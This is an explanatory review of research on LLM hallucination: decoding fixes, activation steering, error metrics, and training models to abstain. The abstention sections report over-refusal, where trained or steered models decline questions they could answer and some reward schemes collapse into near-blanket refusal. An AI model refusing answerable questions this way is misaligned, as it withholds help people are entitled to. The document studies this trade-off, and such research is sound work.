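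Simpler measures did much less. The effect of repeating the neglected words in the prompt ranged from an 8.5% fall in the rate to a rise of about 10%, so drawing attention to a word evidently does not ensure that these models use it. On the Celebrity questions, neither extra instructions to satisfy every condition nor step-by-step reasoning changed the rate by more than 4.2%.

The 2025 tests are more informative because they count exact right answers. Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, and with DoLa, an earlier contrastive method. DoLa needs no second prompt. It compares the predictions that different layers of the same model would make. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

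| Test | Model | Greedy | DoLa | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama-2-7B-chat | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Mistral-7B | 31.3 | 34.9 | 42.5 |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-2-7B-chat | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| NQ-Swap | Mistral-7B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 27.7 |
| Overshadow, event times | Llama-2-7B-chat | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| Overshadow, event times | Mistral-7B | 39.5 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
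| Overshadow, random tokens | Llama-2-7B-chat | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| Overshadow, random tokens | Mistral-7B | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 |

The paper highlights CoDA's largest gain over greedy decoding on each benchmark: 13.1 points on MemoTrap and 18.3 on NQ-Swap, both with Llama, and 27.9 on Overshadow, with Mistral. Measured against DoLa, these gains are 9.4, 13.0 and 14.9 points. On the other three MemoTrap tasks, CoDA gained between 5.5 and 9.2 points over greedy decoding. It was the best method in every comparison.

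Two of these benchmarks, MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, test whether a model follows its prompt when it conflicts with what the model has memorised, rather than whether the model knows true facts. In MemoTrap, the model must, for example, end "Actions speak louder than" with the word "thoughts". NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with a random name and counts that name as correct. The gains on these benchmarks show that CoDA makes a model follow the prompt more closely in such conflicts. That reduces unsupported statements when the prompt is reliable, but it could also make the model more likely to accept a false premise in a user's question.

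Only Overshadow tests the kind of error the method was designed for, and its facts are invented. Scores on its questions about event times rose by more than 20 points with both models. This is a little surprising, because those questions are distinguished by a whole description of an event, and CoDA removes only one token at a time. Removing part of the description may be enough to reveal which answer the rest of the question makes more likely.

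CoDA's scores on random tokens also fell as the imbalance ratio and the relative length increased. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavier over-generalisation makes the suppressed knowledge harder to extract. The toy model fits this explanation if more imbalance raises $w$, because the margin between B and A then narrows. But these scores don't measure the gain over greedy decoding, so the decline also reflects harder questions.

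### General benchmarks and computing costs

An appendix to the 2025 paper tests CoDA on five general benchmarks with Llama-2-7B:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Greedy | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| NaturalQuestions | Factual questions | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 42.7 | 41.2 |

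Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which seems fair for these tests, though the losses of 1.8 and 1.5 points hint at slightly worse performance on tasks where no word needs amplifying. None of the five tests involves writing a long answer, where one poor choice of token could lead to many more. The 2024 paper includes no general benchmarks.

Neither paper reports how much computation the extra runs of the model require. Judging by the procedure, finding the ignored word in a 20-token question could take 20 extra runs. If the software then applies the subtraction to every token of the answer, it has to run the model on two prompts instead of one for each token. It can process many of these runs in parallel, so the delay may be modest for a short question, but testing every token of a long document would take a lot of computation.

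Testing only a few likely candidates takes less computation and seems to work about as well as testing every token. Zhang and colleagues used four standard tools that pick out names in a text to choose which parts of the prompt to remove. On event times, CoDA scored between 63.7% and 67.4% with these tools, compared with 65.0% when it tried the tokens in turn.

The methods also need the model's probabilities for every plausible token, which a company that offers only a chat service may not provide. Zhang and colleagues could not test the 2024 method on GPT-3.5 because they lacked access. All their results come from models with at most 13 billion parameters. It is unknown how much the methods would help current models, which may already use the distinguishing word far better.

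### Errors that spread through a long answer

Everything so far concerns short answers. In a long answer, one wrong statement can lead to others, so correcting the first might prevent several. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how this changes with model size. A web-search system based on Claude checked each claim in the answers of 11 open models. These are the results for the Qwen3 family on a set of open-ended factual prompts:

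| Parameters | False claims at the start of an answer | Relative rise by the end | Claims supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 37.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 65.0% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 68.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 75.2% |

Larger models begin with fewer errors, but their error rate then rises faster in relative terms. The largest model is still the most accurate overall. Its error rate rises by 152.8%, from 11% to about 28%, which is far below the 63% at which the smallest model starts. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the table does not support that as a general statement.

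The same distinction applies to how errors follow one another. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model. But the rate of false claims after true ones fell from 74% to 29% between these two models, so the rate after false ones must have fallen too, from about 80% to about 50%. The ratio is higher in the larger model mainly because that model makes fewer false claims after true ones.

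To study how the errors spread, Chakrabarti compared each model $M$ with a stronger one, $O$, and measured their disagreement about each possible next token $x$:

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

The average of $\delta$ over the tokens that $M$ might choose is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Chakrabarti calls the variance of $\delta$ *decoding risk*. Two models can agree closely on average while one strongly favours a few tokens to which the other gives very low probability. After the first false claim, the model's uncertainty about its next token halved within one token, but its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The model was writing fluently and confidently again while continuing from a false statement.

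Chakrabarti then reduced the variance without changing the average. When the two models disagreed strongly, the software replaced $p_M$ with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the original average of $\delta$. The squared term makes tokens less likely when their disagreement is far from that average, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The software chooses $\nu$ at each step so that the average stays at $\mu$.

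At the best setting for each of six models from three families, the correction removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. The answers stayed nearly the same length, and the number of claims changed by at most about 10%, so the models were not simply stating fewer facts. Applying the correction only between a false claim and the next claim still prevented 21–60% of the second errors.

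This is good evidence that changing the choice of words can stop errors from spreading, even with the parameters fixed, but weaker evidence that variance itself is the cause. The stronger model's knowledge still affects the calculation when the average is fixed, because $\delta$ depends on which tokens that model assigns low probability. The smaller model may simply have benefited from that knowledge.

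The method also needs the stronger model to run alongside the weaker one, and a developer who can run the stronger model could usually let it answer instead. Chakrabarti therefore presents the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve. CoDA doesn't need a second model because it compares a model with itself, but it has no outside source of knowledge. Chakrabarti did not test whether common facts were overriding rarer ones, so we don't know how many of the first errors CoDA could have prevented.

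### Changing the model's internal activations

Software can also alter a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token on the way to a prediction. Huang and colleagues did this by removing connections from a small model to recover a rare fact. They automated more of the procedure than a demonstration requires. Their software finds the neglected word with the simplified CoDA measure, replaces it with "something", and compares the activations for the two prompts to see which connections matter.

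The method also guesses the right answer by looking for a token that ranks higher when other parts of the prompt are missing, so in principle it needs no answer key. But a wrong guess would make it strengthen a wrong answer, and Huang and colleagues did not report how often the guess is right. They acknowledge that the corrections are specific to each example and would need a much broader evaluation.

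*Activation steering* is simpler. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They tested the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model, Gemma 2, got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

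Some features responded almost only to one group or the other, across all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were more active for these songs, and the "known" features were less active.

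They then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names of each kind, using random features as a comparison. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time, and could make it refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but the steered model made up facts about him. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers prevented the model from using the "unknown" direction.

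So these features affect whether the model answers. But the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the steering used a push about twice the size of the activations. It is less clear how finely a developer could adjust refusals this way.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seems to decline to answer by default, and features for known names, such as Michael Jordan's, switch this refusal off. The model can then answer wrongly when a name is familiar but it lacks the requested fact. In the paper's example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal in such a case.

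Such features are of limited use against over-generalisation because they register whether the model recognises a name, not whether it has the particular fact or will choose it over a more common one. The model recognises every word in a request for female AI scientists, so a feature of this kind would not stop it from naming Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Strengthening the "unknown" feature might prevent this error, but it would also block a correct answer.

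It could even worsen the underlying problem in a model that does not refuse. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" directions reduce how much later parts of the network attend to the name, and the network needs that attention to retrieve facts about it. In Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a similar loss of attention accompanied increased hallucination.

Steering can also target the general tendency to invent facts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found a direction for this tendency by comparing a model's activations when it was following instructions to make things up and when it was following instructions not to. Subtracting the direction at run time reduced invention, but strong steering also lowered MMLU scores. They had more success adding the direction during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise encourage invention, which preserved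 MMLU scores better. Because the steering already pushed the model towards invention, training changed the parameters less in that direction, and the developer could switch the steering off afterwards. Both methods target the tendency to make things up, however, and a model that errs because it ranks a common answer above a rare one may need a different correction.

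## Can a model be trained to say it does not know without refusing too much?

A model can also over-generalise the habit of answering. In most training text, questions are followed by answers and rarely by "I don't know", so a model may answer even when it lacks the fact. Abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") avoids such errors. But a model can learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, which is called over-refusal.

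Several groups have trained small models to abstain. The most successful methods cut wrong answers to short factual questions by roughly 40% to 80%, with only a modest loss of correct ones. Abstention is less clearly helpful when a common fact overrides a rarer one, because the model can be confident in the wrong answer.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring sustains this habit, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader, which may still score a fair answer containing a hallucination higher than "I don't know".

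Benchmarks affect models indirectly, because developers compare models by their benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning also often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as its reward.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as the successor to o4-mini.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
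|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

In the table, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to abstain.

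### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold $t$, the penalty should therefore be

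$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for a threshold of 0.75, and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that would put the threshold at about 0.67.

Some school and university entrance exams already deduct marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks do the same and state in each question how confident a model should be before answering. If this threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains does better when the penalty for errors is high, and one that rarely abstains does better when it is low. If the question states the threshold, a single model can adapt and do well in both cases.

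Developers could also try to encourage abstention in pre-training by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM Think that this might have undesirable consequences. Researchers don't fully understand why ordinary next-token prediction works so well, so they can't rule out that changing it would make models worse overall.

The threshold rule works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. In the toy model at $w = 0.7$, the wrong answer to the rare question has a probability of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. These are the results for three weights:

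| Weight on the shared words | Preferred answer | Confidence | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.4 | B (correct) | 0.60 | Answers correctly | Abstains |
| w = 0.7 | A (wrong) | 0.69 | Answers wrongly | Abstains |
| w = 0.9 | A (wrong) | 0.89 | Answers wrongly | Answers wrongly |

Raising the threshold to 0.75 prevents the error at $w = 0.7$, but it also blocks a correct answer at $w = 0.4$ and has no effect at $w = 0.9$. At $w = 1$ the model is equally confident on the common and the rare question, so no threshold can block the wrong answer without also blocking the right one.

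A simple calibration check would not detect this problem, because at $w = 0.7$ the model's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.990 over the 100 common questions and the rare one.

Training can in principle do better than a fixed confidence threshold, because the reward depends on whether the answer was right, not on how confident the model was. The model might learn to recognise signs other than low confidence that it is about to make a mistake.

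### Adding unanswerable problems

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards can make a model less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a similar finding that fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24%.

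To remedy this, Shi and colleagues made some of the training problems unanswerable. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems by, for example, removing a necessary detail. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't say where the run starts, 37 also fits, so the model should reply "I don't know".

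The reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Every prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Right, school mathematics | Right, competition mathematics |
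|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to refuse when only a small share of the training problems were unanswerable, and what they learned in mathematics carried over to factual questions. The smallest model needed a share of 30%. Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which fits most of their tests, but accuracy on the competition problems fell by 3 to 10 points. That test has only 40 problems, though they averaged the results over eight runs. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

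They did not measure over-refusal directly, so the lost accuracy could come from refusals or from wrong answers. The factual test contains only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could therefore have scored 99% either by recognising that the questions were unanswerable or by refusing factual questions indiscriminately.

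The training data may also have taught some unnecessary refusals. Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and judged about 87% suitable.

Recognising that a question leaves out necessary information is also different from recognising that the model doesn't know the answer. A question that triggers over-generalisation usually has a correct answer, and nothing in its wording indicates that the model will get it wrong.

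### Rewarding right answers and abstentions differently

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the rule above, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above one half.

They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-way reward, the abstention scores higher, and training makes it more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely.

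The group trained each model on one set of questions and tested it on four. These are the average results when the models had no documents to consult, in per cent:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
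| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

TruthRL removed more than half of Llama's wrong answers and only about one right answer per hundred questions. Qwen lost four right answers per hundred. The right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers, by 6 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen, so a model trained to abstain also misses accuracy it could otherwise have gained. Some of those extra right answers were probably lucky guesses.

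TruthRL raised Llama's share of correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% when the model could consult retrieved documents.

To train a model with R-Tuning, an older method that uses ordinary fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target answer if none was right. On a school mathematics test that was not part of the training, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training.

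This comparison may be unfair to R-Tuning. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a version of R-Tuning in which the model always answers and then adds whether it is sure. This version should suppress fewer right answers.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of $a$, answering is worthwhile when $p - (1-p) > a$, so the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. These results are for Llama with retrieved documents, on the same kind of questions as in training:

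| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again removed more right answers than wrong ones. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

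### Checking the whole response

Abstention is more complicated in long responses because they can contain both true and false statements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a second model found no contradiction between it and documents from the web, and 0 if it found any.

This reward is the same for "I don't know" as for a correct answer, so by itself it gives the model no incentive to answer. To keep the model useful, Chen and colleagues also penalised it for moving away from its original output probabilities, and they stopped training if its score on any test of general capability fell by more than 10%.

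These are the results for Qwen3-8B when it could decline to answer. PopQA asks about facts of varying popularity, and GPQA contains difficult science questions:

| Test | Wrong before → after | Abstained after | Accuracy when it answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71.2% → 26.8% | 55.2% | 22.3% → 40.2% |
| GPQA | 50.0% → 28.3% | 27.5% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

Training lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly by about 2 percentage points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training. The model had therefore not lost knowledge, but it sometimes declined questions it could have answered correctly. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

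Chen and colleagues tested other skills more thoroughly than most groups:

| Skill | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 87.2 | 85.2 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics | Minerva | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Code | HumanEval | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| Code | MBPP | 67.4 | 67.6 |

The average score over ten tests of general capability rose from 61.6 to 62.2. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the average fell by half a point, and the rate of wrong answers to short questions fell from 68.7% to 41.9%.

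These results depend on the details of the reward. When the group instead rewarded the share of claims that documents supported, the larger model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, because the model learned to write vague but true statements. The all-or-nothing reward also failed when the penalty for changing the output was too weak, because the model then produced short, uninformative responses, which rarely contain errors. The group used a penalty three times as strong for the smaller model as for the larger one, so a developer would probably have to tune the penalty for each model.

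### When training leads to blanket refusal

An error penalty can also teach a model to refuse almost everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number $v$ into a probability. The push that training gives to $v$ on one question is

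$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

- $q$ is the chance that the model's answer is right, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for an error.
- $v_0$ is the value of $v$ before training.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

The factor in front of the brackets is 0.25 if the model answers half the time, but 0.01 if it answers 1% of the time. This factor multiplies both the reward and the pull towards the original model, so both almost disappear when the model rarely answers.

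If each question had its own $v$, the model would still learn to answer the questions it can solve. But a network uses the same parameters for many questions, so when the model would lose points by answering everything, training first lowers its tendency to answer in general, including on easy questions. The model may then take a very long time to recover. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later began to answer again, but they ran that test only once.

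GRPO can also cancel the intended penalty. It usually divides each response's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of $G$ responses is an answer with reward $r$ and the others are abstentions with reward 0. The answer's adjusted score is then

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

In this situation, the size of the penalty does not affect the threshold. A developer who set the penalty to 9 to get a threshold of 0.9 would get 0.5 instead.

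TruthRL did not lead to this kind of collapse, even though Llama would have lost points by answering every question. This may be because Che and colleagues' proofs do not cover an ordinary transformer that uses the same parameters for answers and refusals. Their result is better evidence that collapse is a risk than that it usually happens.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a related threshold on school mathematics. A right answer earned $r$, abstaining earned $b$ and a wrong answer earned nothing, so attempting a problem has the higher expected reward when $pr > b$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. The model was right about 70% of the time before training. It never came to refuse nearly everything when attempting had the higher expected reward. When the expected reward for abstaining was higher by a large enough margin, every run ended with the model answering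 at most 20% of the problems. A reward based on average accuracy can therefore suppress many right answers instead of teaching the model which questions to avoid.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a separate reward for refusing each training question, equal to one minus the share of attempts the model gets right. The method adjusts this reward if the model refuses too much or too little overall. At $w = 0.7$, the toy model answers the rare question correctly 31% of the time, so refusing would earn 0.69 before the adjustment. The model's misplaced confidence in A does not affect the reward, which is an advantage over a confidence threshold. But the model would still have to recognise similar questions outside the training data, where nobody has measured its accuracy.

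Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model always answer and also report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If its real chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for the report is

$$1 - q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2$$

This is highest when $c = q$, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or understating its confidence. A separate reward encourages right answers. When the model is in use, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, and can change that threshold without retraining. In experiments, the method improved accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions.

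Nearly all of this work uses questions whose answers a program or another model can check. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) points out that the same is true of several other recent methods, so it is unclear how well they would work on matters of judgement. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention learned in fine-tuning often transfers poorly to other subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

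### False statements in a model's own reasoning

A reward that depends only on the final answer can reinforce falsehoods in the reasoning before it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they may propose a false fact, reject it and still reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the whole text more likely, including the false fact.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember false statements they generate during post-training. They trained six open models on factual questions, some of them general trivia and others about a set of articles and stories. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement.

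They collected false statements from responses with a correct final answer and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After the training step that reinforced a statement, models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training data, so a general change in the models is unlikely to explain the effect.

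Retracting a statement did not protect against the effect, which differed by at most 0.18 points between statements the model had rejected in its reasoning and those it had not. A penalty for departing from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point on average.

The effect was stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO is responsible, because it gives more weight to a right answer when right answers are rare. In a group of eight responses, a right one has an adjusted score of about 2.6 if it is the only one, but about 0.4 if seven are right. Any false statements in the only right response to a hard question therefore get about seven times as much reinforcement as those in a right response to an easy question.

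The training also made the models less likely to abstain. When "None of the above" was the right choice, they picked it 7.23 percentage points less often after training had reinforced the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal did not test a reward for abstaining, but a reward such as TruthRL's also depends on the final response and could have the same side effect. Their main tests were multiple-choice, so the increases do not measure how often a model would state the falsehood unprompted.

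### Instructions and external gates

A developer can also encourage abstention without training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) argues for comparing trained abstention with methods that need fewer resources, such as prompting the model or selecting which of its answers to release.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, an external gate that blocks poorly supported answers, and both together. The gate calculates

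$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

- $A$ is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority.
- $P$ measures how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded.
- $C$ is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

It blocks any answer for which $S$ is above 0.55. The main test had only 50 questions. Ten were answerable from the supplied text, and the model should have abstained on the other 40, for reasons such as missing information or sources that contradicted each other. This is how often three older OpenAI models answered wrongly or when they should have abstained:

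| Model | No measure | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each wrongly abstained on one of the ten answerable questions. The gate caused no wrongful abstentions, but those caused by the instruction remained when both measures were used. Adding the gate made no difference for the two GPT-4o models and prevented one error in 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results give little support to Hintsanen's conclusion that the two measures work best together.

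The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5 Turbo in a second test of 100 questions with no supporting text. The instruction alone made the model abstain on 62 of them, and the gate blocked all 100 answers. But Hintsanen counted even true answers as hallucinations, so this test cannot detect over-refusal.

The gate's main weakness was in handling contradictory sources, where it let through errors on seven of the ten questions for both GPT-4o models. The models picked one source and consistently gave its answer, which made the answer look well supported. An over-generalised answer could pass for a similar reason. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time and under every rewording, $A$ and $P$ are both 1. Even if none of the answer's words appear in the supplied text, $S$ is only 0.33, well below the level at which the gate blocks an answer.

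## Do models that hallucinate less lose general capability?

Studies of single methods have found mixed effects on general capability. When Shi, Zhao and Song taught models to refuse unanswerable problems, the models' scores on competition mathematics fell by 3 to 10 points. The factuality reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* slightly raised the larger model's average score on general tests. But researchers were usually testing methods they had proposed themselves, and most of the models were small.

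Comparisons of released models are less controlled but cover much more capable systems. In these comparisons, the more capable models in a family usually hallucinate less, so there is no sign of a general trade-off. But some models achieve a low hallucination rate by declining many questions. Whether that looks like an improvement depends on how the benchmark counts errors.

### Three ways to count errors

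Suppose a model gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong, and leaves $N$ unanswered. Benchmarks divide the wrong answers by different totals:

$$\text{over all questions} = \frac{W}{R+W+N}, \qquad \text{over questions not answered correctly} = \frac{W}{W+N}, \qquad \text{per answer} = \frac{W}{R+W}$$

Benchmarks of long answers usually report errors per claim, which is like errors per answer except that one response contains many claims.

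In the following example, a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. The software then withholds half of the model's answers at random. The last row shows a different model that has learned more facts but almost always guesses instead of declining.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Errors over all questions | Errors over questions not answered correctly | Errors per answer |
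|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Half its answers withheld | 25 | 20 | 55 | 20% | 27% | 44% |
| More knowledgeable | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% | 18% |

Withholding half of a model's answers at random halves its errors over all questions and cuts its errors over questions not answered correctly from 80% to 27%. But the model has learned nothing, cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and gives half as many right answers. Of the three error rates, only errors per answer given shows no improvement.

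The more knowledgeable model has the lowest rate by two of the measures. It has the highest by the third, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, because it guesses wrongly on 18 of the 20 questions it doesn't get right. This third measure helps show what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it compares models on different questions, and those a knowledgeable model still gets wrong are likely to be the hardest.

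### Unsupported claims in conversations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) measured errors per claim in three-turn conversations. Each conversation began with one of 950 prepared questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and another model then asked two follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. An automatic judge looked up each source, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, the judge instead checked whether a response used software packages or functions that don't exist.

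This is a strict standard, since a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. These are the average rates without web search:

| Family | Least capable | Middle | Most capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, standard) | 85.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 79.5% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
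| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 69.5% | – | 61.9% |

The hallucination rate falls as capability rises in all three model families. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' claim that larger models are more prone to overshadowing. But *HalluHard* counts every kind of unsupported claim, so overshadowing could be becoming more common while other errors fall by more.

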